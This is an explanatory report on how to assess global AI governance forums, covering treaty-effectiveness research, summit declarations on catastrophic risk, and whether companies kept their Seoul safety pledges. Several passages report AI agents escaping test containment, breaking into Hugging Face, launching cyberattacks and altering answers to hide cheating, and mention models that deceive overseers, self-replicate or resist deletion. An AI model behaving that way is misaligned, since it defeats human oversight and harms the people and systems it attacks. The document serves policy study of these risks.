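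Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the evidence but not the conclusion. They imagined a school-board member who has cut music funding and then counts the wrong notes at concerts. Her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a better-funded district, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to negotiate and seldom spend years on one they expect to break.

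The board member did not measure difficulty. Downs and colleagues called the difficulty of a treaty its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the acid-rain case, 19 of the 25 countries would have cut sulphur emissions by the Helsinki Protocol's 30% even with no regime, according to the estimates in Helm and Sprinz. Compliance in those countries is therefore poor evidence that the protocol worked. Similarly, some of the companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024 had already published one.

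Downs and colleagues also modelled why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Each gains from the agreement but would gain more, for a while, by cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, the threat of retaliating for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even the threat of retaliating forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the logic holds for any promise that hurts those who keep it while others break it, which probably includes an agreement to delay the release of a profitable AI model.

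The economist Scott Barrett adds participation as a criterion. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to do a great deal. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. When he wrote, all but four states had joined the UN climate convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any country to reduce emissions.

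Improving one condition often damages another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for richer countries, Canada and Japan would join only if they got more credit for the carbon their land absorbs. This kept two important members in the treaty but made it less effective. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements are either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". The best-known exception is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

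Barrett gives the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an example of a system that works. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against the tariffs. The European Union (EU) then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat worked because the EU was willing to carry it out, and because neither side wanted to leave the WTO and lose the benefits of membership.

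The Global Dialogue has very broad participation but no depth, because it doesn't ask states to do anything they could fail to do. Its members also have nothing comparable to foreign market access that they could withhold from a state that broke a promise.

### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and his colleagues published the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically, and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones.

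The treaties in these studies covered security, human rights, the environment, maritime issues, humanitarian crises, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance agreements consistently had the effects governments intended. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, notes that some treaties may even have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, to decreases. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they ignore the treaties.

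The team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, and it is discouraging for the many AI proposals that rely on public registries and progress reports. But governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding sanctions to a different treaty would help less than this association suggests.

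A finding of "no measurable effect" also doesn't prove that a treaty had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to tell. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared two large research projects and reached the more favourable conclusion that environmental regimes do make a difference. The two findings may be partly compatible, because a regime includes scientific work, regular meetings and informal pressure, which can affect countries both inside and outside a treaty. A study that only compares the two groups can miss those shared effects.

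Every study in the review concerned a treaty, and the Global Dialogue does not make treaties, so the review cannot show that the Dialogue is useless or that it would do better with a binding text. But the review does undermine the assumption that a forum should be judged by whether it produces a treaty, because it gives reason to doubt that a new AI treaty without enforcement would achieve much.

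Two of the findings seem more relevant to a forum for discussion, though neither is easy to apply. First, treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have weaker effects. Poirier and Hoffman think this may happen because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. A forum that doesn't negotiate a text avoids that problem, but it also doesn't produce a written agreement.

Studies found the largest effects when a treaty was signed, much smaller ones when countries ratified it, and none when it came into legal force. The team attributes this more to governments influencing one another during negotiations than to the legal duty that follows. If so, talks might change behaviour even if they don't produce a treaty. However, the governments in these studies were negotiating a document they would have to sign, and they may take a series of speeches less seriously. Some may also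 have signed because they were about to change their policies anyway.

### Common errors

Attendance is weak evidence that a forum has succeeded, even though the figures are available on the first day. Governments attend most readily when attending requires nothing of them. Barrett observes that China and India took part in the Kyoto Protocol only because it did not require them to reduce their emissions. Attendance does matter when the problem is exclusion, as it was for the 118 countries that had no part in earlier AI initiatives. Even then, it is worth checking whether those countries influenced the agenda or the summary.

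Hosts should not evaluate their own meetings, because they have invested money and reputation in them and choose which facts to publish. They are still the best source for some facts, such as who spoke and which proposals delegates discussed, so an assessor should use their records but disregard their praise for the meeting. In their study of acid-rain agreements, Helm and Sprinz sought at least one senior expert from government, one from campaign groups and one from universities in each of the ten countries, so that no single group decided what the agreements had achieved.

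Assessors should publish their criteria in advance, because changing the standard afterwards can make almost any meeting look successful. When governments fail to agree on a text, organisers praise the frank exchange of views instead. Critics also change the standard when they condemn a forum for lacking a treaty that nobody had asked it to write. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for a review by Hoffman's team, listed the comparisons the review would make, including those by policy area, enforcement and number of member countries. Researchers also set out three tests for the Paris summit a month before it opened. New facts may justify a different standard later, but the assessor should then report the result under the old one as well.

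The hardest error to avoid is crediting a forum with changes that would have happened anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines for when nobody has a good estimate of what would have happened without an agreement: the situation on the day of the agreement, or a continuation of the trend before it. The trend is usually better for AI, because laws and company practices are changing quickly with or without UN meetings. Before a session opens, an assessor can also list the laws, pledges and testing programmes that governments and companies have already announced. Some of these may exist partly because a meeting was approaching and ministers needed something to announce. If a company uses the New York session to announce that it is starting tests it had planned to begin a month later, the Dialogue deserves credit only for bringing them forward by a month.

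## Testing for shared recognition of catastrophic risk

A declaration that AI could cause a catastrophe is only an output, but it may matter more than most outputs. Governments decide how tightly to restrain their own companies partly by guessing what other governments will do, and a public statement can change those guesses.

### Why private belief is not enough

Suppose two governments each host a company that is about to release a profitable but dangerous model. If both governments make their companies wait, each country gains 10 points (the numbers are invented). If only one does, its country gains nothing and the other gains 6. If neither does, each gains 3. Both governments understand the danger and would most like both companies to wait.

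If a government thinks the other will wait with probability p, it expects 10p points from waiting and 6p + 3(1 − p) from going ahead. Waiting is better only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Two governments that agree completely about the danger may therefore both go ahead, because each doubts that the other takes it seriously.

*Shared recognition* means that states agree a danger is real and needs joint action, and say so openly enough that each knows the others hold the same view. Private briefings can convince each government of the danger without making it any less suspicious of the others.

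Recognizing the risk does not help in every case. If going ahead alone earned 12 points instead of 6, each government would go ahead whatever it expected the other to do, and only the kind of enforcement that Downs and colleagues described would stop it. How governments judge the danger partly determines which case AI resembles. A government that expects the winner of a race to lose control of its own systems has little reason to want to win.

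### A scale for recognition

The five-level scale below is this reference's own and not an established measure.

| Level | What happened at the meeting |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody mentioned catastrophic risk |
| 1 | Some speakers raised it |
| 2 | The chairs stated it in their own name |
| 3 | Governments named it in a text they agreed |
| 4 | Governments also named the specific capability or behaviour that would trigger action |

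A general reference to "risks" or "safety" does not count as recognition of catastrophic risk, because it could equally refer to problems such as biased hiring tools. A text need not use the word "catastrophic" to count if it is about biological weapons or loss of human control.

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, because only an agreed text shows each government what the others accept. A session of the Global Dialogue that ends with only a co-chairs' summary can therefore reach level 2 at most. For level 4, governments might agree that a developer must withdraw a model and alert other states if the model can copy itself to outside computers and resist deletion.

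Alongside the scale, evaluators need to measure whether the states that host frontier developers accept the text. A hundred signatures from countries without such companies would give the US government very little evidence of China's views. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Geneva meeting, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that these developers are basically in two countries, the United States and China. Britain and France matter too, but if either the United States or China rejects a text, the main doubt remains about whether those two countries both recognise the risk.

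### Four summits on the scale

The first AI summit produced the plainest wording. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control". The declaration reaches level 3 but not level 4, because the signatories resolved only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide when action is appropriate.

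At Seoul, leaders and ministers adopted separate texts, both of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU referred only to a "broad range of risks". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further the next day, recognising "severe risks" from any model that could meaningfully help non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw similar risks in models that might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by replicating without permission.

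These are suitable subjects for a trigger, but the ministers did not settle how much help with a weapon would be too much, or what a government should do about it. They planned to work on thresholds, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this to the press as a commitment. Without agreed thresholds or responses, the ministerial statement stays at level 3, though it is closer to level 4 than any other summit text. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

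The signatories in Paris dropped the subject of catastrophic risk. They promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported, and singled out the risk to the integrity of information. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories, which the BBC says included China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, whereas a British spokesperson complained that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". An assessor would therefore be wrong to treat Britain's refusal as a denial of the danger.

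Agreement was widest in New Delhi, but the summit's declaration does not contain the word "risk". The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States. ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives a later total of 91, which appears to include the EU and the fund. The governments noted only that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important, and they included "industry-led voluntary measures" among the remedies.

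| Text | Level | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 3 | Accepted | Accepted | 26 countries and the EU; New Zealand later |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 0 | Accepted | Did not join | 9 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 3, with triggers left for later | Accepted | Did not join | 26 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 0 | Refused | Accepted | About 60 countries and blocs; Britain refused |
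| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | Accepted | Accepted | 85 countries and two organisations at first |

The United States and China have jointly acknowledged catastrophic risk from AI only at Bletchley. The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories and far less content, which fits Barrett's prediction that broad agreements tend to be shallow. But four meetings are too few to establish that wider participation caused the thinner text, especially since the hosts also chose different themes and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris.

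### Where the powers stood in late 2026

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's yearly debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. This shows that countries are paying attention to AI, but it does not show that they recognize a catastrophic risk. South Korea's president, for instance, was mainly worried that countries would share the benefits unequally, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

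France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

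Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". The heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic also spoke. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

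Governments responded very differently. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company leaders were right and that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and wanted every country to be free to choose its AI.

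The meeting counts as level 1. The French foreign minister, who chaired it, compared AI with the early atomic age, but he was giving his own government's view. The American objection was mainly about how to respond to the danger. A government can accept that a danger exists and still oppose any international body to deal with it, so an assessor should record the two positions separately.

Two days later, the White House announced an agreement with China that fits poorly with its speeches. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They promised a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", following Trump's preference. Neither government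 named a catastrophe, but each told its own public what it had told the other, which is how shared recognition begins. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay is good evidence that influential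 people in China take the danger seriously, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and American officials may reasonably wonder how far it reflects policy.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Self-improvement without human direction is specific enough to serve as a trigger for action if governments can agree on how to detect it and what to do next.

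### What happens when nobody knows the danger point

Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, tested in the laboratory how people respond to a catastrophe they can prevent only by acting together. In their experiment, published in 2012 as *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, students played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute chips to a common pool, at a personal cost. If the pool stayed below a certain level, everyone lost a large sum. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

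Barrett and Dannenberg compared four versions of their game. In the first, players knew both the danger point, 150 chips, and the size of the loss. In the second, they did not know how large the loss would be. In the third, the danger point could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, players knew neither the danger point nor the loss exactly.

Most groups that knew the danger point avoided the catastrophe, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the danger point was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and hardly any group was safe. Players still endorsed collective goals, but they did not contribute enough to meet them.

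A simplified version with invented sums shows why. Each of ten players may buy up to 20 chips at €1 each, and a catastrophe costs every player €30. If the danger point is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, the tenth player can spend €15 to save €30. Buying is clearly worthwhile. (If nobody else has bought any, it is pointless, so even here players need to expect the others to contribute.)

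Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Once the pool has passed 100, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.30 to the player who buys the chip, but the chip costs €1. The reduction is worth €3 to the group, so all ten players would be better off if everyone kept buying, but each does better by stopping.

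Better information can reverse this. If scientists narrow the range to between 140 and 160, each chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by five points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than the chip costs. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a second experiment, published in 2014 as *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*. They found a threshold of this kind. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was small and almost always failed when it was large, so a modest reduction in uncertainty achieved very little if it remained above the threshold.

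Much like the students with the wide range, the Bletchley signatories agreed that there was a catastrophe to avoid but not on where it began. The results suggest that naming a danger in this way may change little. They also suggest that governments need not agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be before they act, if they can agree on what would bring it close.

However, a laboratory game is weak evidence about how states behave. The players were students with equal means and small sums at stake. They had no voters, no rival companies and no military advantage to gain from holding back. Officials can also negotiate for years, watch one another and punish a state that cheats.

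In the game, the danger point was a fact, and a group that missed it lost money automatically. A trigger in an AI agreement would instead be a line that governments had chosen. A company might cross it without causing any harm, or cause a catastrophe without crossing it. An agreed trigger can still help governments coordinate, because each knows when the others are supposed to act, but it does not by itself create the strong incentive that the students had. Creating that incentive would require good evidence that the line is close to the real danger, or penalties for crossing it.

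Some groups have already proposed lines. On the first day of the Geneva meeting, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, presented a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks at a separate event in the city. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, lists the four dangers it covers:

- powerful cyberattacks, including the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch
- help with biological and chemical weapons
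- manipulation of people on a large scale
- irreversible loss of human control

The think tank's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested treating a model as high-risk if its developer used between 10^26 and 10^27 units of computation. Regulators can measure computation fairly easily, but it is only a proxy for danger, since a more efficient developer may build an equally dangerous model with less. Governments would also still have to choose a threshold within that range, because the upper figure is ten times the lower one.

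Capability triggers are closer to the danger but harder to apply. For example, Bengio told the Security Council that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment in July 2026, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. Ministers meeting in Seoul two years earlier had listed circumventing safeguards and deception among the behaviours that could pose severe risks, but their statement did not set a threshold or a response. If it had, governments would have had to decide in July whether OpenAI's agents had crossed the threshold.

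### Whether to use this test at all

Many people think a forum should not earn credit for recognising catastrophic risk. One objection, made in the Global Digital Rights Coalition's submission, is that the subject crowds out present harms. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that the commercial and national-security concerns of a few places often frame the global debate. This framing can hide harms that are harder to count, such as exploitative work, the abuse of women online and the exclusion of smaller languages.

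Critics also suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them, by making their products sound impressive to investors and by encouraging expensive safety rules that could keep smaller competitors out. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked. He still told the Security Council that fear-based stories and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. His company depends on openly shared models, so he, like Altman and Amodei, has a commercial interest.

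These are good reasons to examine who benefits from a proposed remedy, but weaker reasons to leave the danger out of the assessment. Bengio, who does not run an AI company, accepted in the same meeting that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. Recognising the risk does not mean accepting the companies' account of what to do about it. Bengio rejected their claim that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

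Bengio told UN News that, given growing evidence of deceptive behaviour, science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or through malicious users. Even people who consider catastrophic risk speculative could accept this statement, because it is about what science doesn't know and includes no probability. Governments could therefore agree on a test for dangerous behaviour while disagreeing sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

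The Panel's leaders do not all stress the same danger. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the integrity of information "the core of the battle" in the same interview. When the UN Secretary-General summarised the Panel's report in Geneva, he gave three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the erosion of truth (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). He also said of increasingly independent systems that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". But two of the three warnings describe problems that already exist, so the Panel's work gives little support to the idea that scientists must choose between present and future harms.

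Bąk and colleagues, who work at the non-governmental organisation AI Safety Asia, do not want to choose either. They asked the Dialogue to set up a permanent group on catastrophic risk with members from every region. The group could commission its own technical assessments, so that poorer countries would not have to adopt the views of rich governments and AI companies. If the Dialogue left the subject out, they probably would have to, because the United States and China would go on discussing it by themselves.

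An assessor can reduce the crowding-out problem by scoring present harms on the same scale. In Geneva, the Secretary-General proposed a child-safety pledge under which an AI system must stop and connect a child to human support when the child shows signs of distress. The pledge was one speaker's proposal, so it reaches only level 1, but it specifies a trigger and a response. None of the summit declarations does that for catastrophic risk.

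## Testing whether commitments have dates and are kept

Governments that agree AI could cause a catastrophe may still do nothing about it. An assessor should also look for time-bound commitments, in which a named party promises to do a stated thing by a stated date. Many promises in summit declarations leave out the date or the party responsible.

### Six questions for any promise

1. Who has to act?
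2. What will they do?
3. By when?
4. What evidence will show that they have done it?
5. Who will check?
6. What happens if they miss the date?

Nobody can break a promise that lacks an actor, an action or a date. The answers to the other three questions affect whether anyone will notice a failure and whether it will have consequences. None of the six questions measures how much a promise requires. A minister who promises to hold a workshop in March could answer them all and change nothing, so an assessor also has to consider depth, as Downs and colleagues defined it.

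The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 made a commitment that fails this test. In the text published by the Australian government, they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The plan sets a date but doesn't require officials to produce anything by then. They could fulfil it by meeting a few times, and no single government was responsible for it because 27 countries and the EU shared the task.

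A version that passes might read:

> Britain and South Korea will publish draft thresholds by 30 September 2024 for AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons and for AI that evades human oversight. By 10 January 2025 each signatory will state publicly, with reasons, whether it accepts each threshold. The chair of the International AI Safety Report will publish a table of the replies one week before the summit in France. A government may not chair a summit session until it has replied.

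This promise is easier to sign because a government could keep it while rejecting every threshold. Each state would also learn from the replies what the others accept. The penalty is mild, but the summit's hosts could have imposed it without a treaty. Some ministers would probably have refused to sign, and it would have been useful to know that in May 2024.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, which opened almost nine months later,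 on 10 February 2025.

The companies also agreed on what they would set out:

- thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, with an explanation of how they chose them
- the safeguards they would use to stay below those thresholds
- what they would do if a model reached a threshold, including not developing or releasing it at all if no safeguard was good enough
- how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in judging the risks

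This promise is much better than the ministers'. It has named actors, a concrete task and a deadline, and anyone can check whether a company has put a document on its website. But the companies and the two host governments appointed nobody to check, and a company that missed the date faced no penalty. The companies also allowed themselves to change their approach later, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

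### How many met the deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the 16, had little left to do because they had already released detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes. METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. According to the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 had published a framework by around the time of the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on personal devices.

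Reviewers who read the documents counted fewer successes. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that only six of the 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the group's tracker showed that four others had partly met the commitments and six had fallen short, so about ten companies had published something on time. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

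The number of companies with a framework rose from three to ten between the two summits. If none of the seven newcomers would have published without the promise, the effectiveness formula gives 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54. That is probably too high, because some companies were willing to publish without having promised to. Magic, a small developer outside the original 16, released its own policy in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their frameworks within about a week of the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, although some of them might have published a few months later anyway.

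### How complete the frameworks were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The companies had not promised to match the nuclear industry, so the typical score of 18% does not measure how well they kept their commitments. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that an outsider could check. Without such conditions, a company can always claim to be below its risk threshold. Seven of the 12 had no role for internal auditors. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether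 to pause development.

A simpler test is to compare companies' policies with what they agreed to in Seoul. Signatories committed to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each company's policy contains. Of the ten original signatories with a policy, eight had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had described when they would halt a release, and only six had described when they would stop developing a model.

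Companies could also weaken a framework after publishing it. In February 2025 xAI used "would" for several of its commitments and promised to have outside testers check its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it had changed "would" to "may" and dropped the promise of outside testing. Reviewers who check only on the day of the deadline would miss such changes.

### Where the promises stood in 2026

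The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. All but DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed the commitments in Seoul. Two of the seven signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline, and neither faced any public sanction.

Mistral replied that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about its overall grade, but it does not explain the missing framework, because Mistral was already known for open models when it promised to publish one.

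The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. For some, a pause now depended on what their competitors did. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3 of its policy, which METR dates to February 2026. It explained its reasons at length, following the Seoul rule that companies should justify changes in public. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with other companies' unexplained changes.

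The substance is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The companies committed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for cases where a rival went ahead. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid breaking the commitment by raising them.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such statement depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that each could verify. There is a good reason for this condition, since a company that stops alone may lose business to a less careful one. But the companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so their promise has no date.

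The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers share that concern. This is a good reason to treat the institute's grades with caution, but it matters less for the finding that two companies have not published a document, which anyone can check.

### What became of the ministers' promise

The ministers set themselves the same deadline as the companies. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, presented the two promises together in the UK government's announcement. Companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Before the Paris summit, CFG still cited the ministers' thresholds as an example of urgent work that was unaddressed or uncoordinated.

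The Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds. In the final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but wrote only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". France had signed the ministers' promise in Seoul and hosted the Paris summit, where it was due. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the organisers ignored the Seoul promises "entirely".

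They also did little for the companies' promise. In November 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference where companies reported on their frameworks, and Dennis and colleagues hoped the summits would become the main place to track such progress. In Paris, companies' frameworks were discussed at hastily arranged events in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the official programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had signed in Seoul.

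The companies probably delivered where the ministers failed partly because their promise was more specific, but the comparison is not clean. A company could publish a framework alone, whereas the ministers needed each other's agreement. A new American president had also taken office three weeks earlier, and Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States did not want existential risk in the Paris statement. More specific wording might not have saved the thresholds, but it would have shown which governments had abandoned them.

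### Whether the Seoul commitments led to laws

A voluntary promise can matter even if companies keep it badly, because legislators may later turn it into a legal duty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) says other initiatives have built on the summit commitments, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. People have made similar claims about two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

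One well-documented link is that all of these rules use the kind of framework that companies had begun to publish voluntarily. Developers that sign the European code have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. METR puts passages from the code and SB 53 beside the companies' policies, and they clearly overlap. California's legislators stated in the bill that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York will require frameworks from large developers when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Payper's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

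The link from Seoul itself to these laws is weaker. Velasco and colleagues assert it for the European code but do not trace how the drafters worked, and they wrote before the Paris summit, when the code was still a draft. Some members of Velasco's team worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had signed the commitments. Similar wording does not prove the link, because the laws and the Seoul text may both draw on an earlier source. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a company first adopted one that September, eight months before Seoul.

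The dates also suggest other explanations:

- **The European code:** EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies signed in Seoul. The Act already provided for codes of practice and already required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Europe would almost certainly have had a code without the summit.
- **SB 53:** Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had introduced an earlier bill in February 2024 that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed that bill in September, and SB 53 was a milder successor.
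- **The RAISE Act:** New York's governor signed it after California had passed SB 53 and presented it as building on California's law. Any influence from Seoul probably came through California.

The Seoul summit most plausibly contributed by spreading the practice. Legislators in 2025 could point to about a dozen companies with frameworks, including several that had none before the summit, which made it harder for the industry to call the requirement unworkable. That may have made the laws easier to pass or affected their details, but there is no good evidence that any of the laws needed the summit in order to pass.

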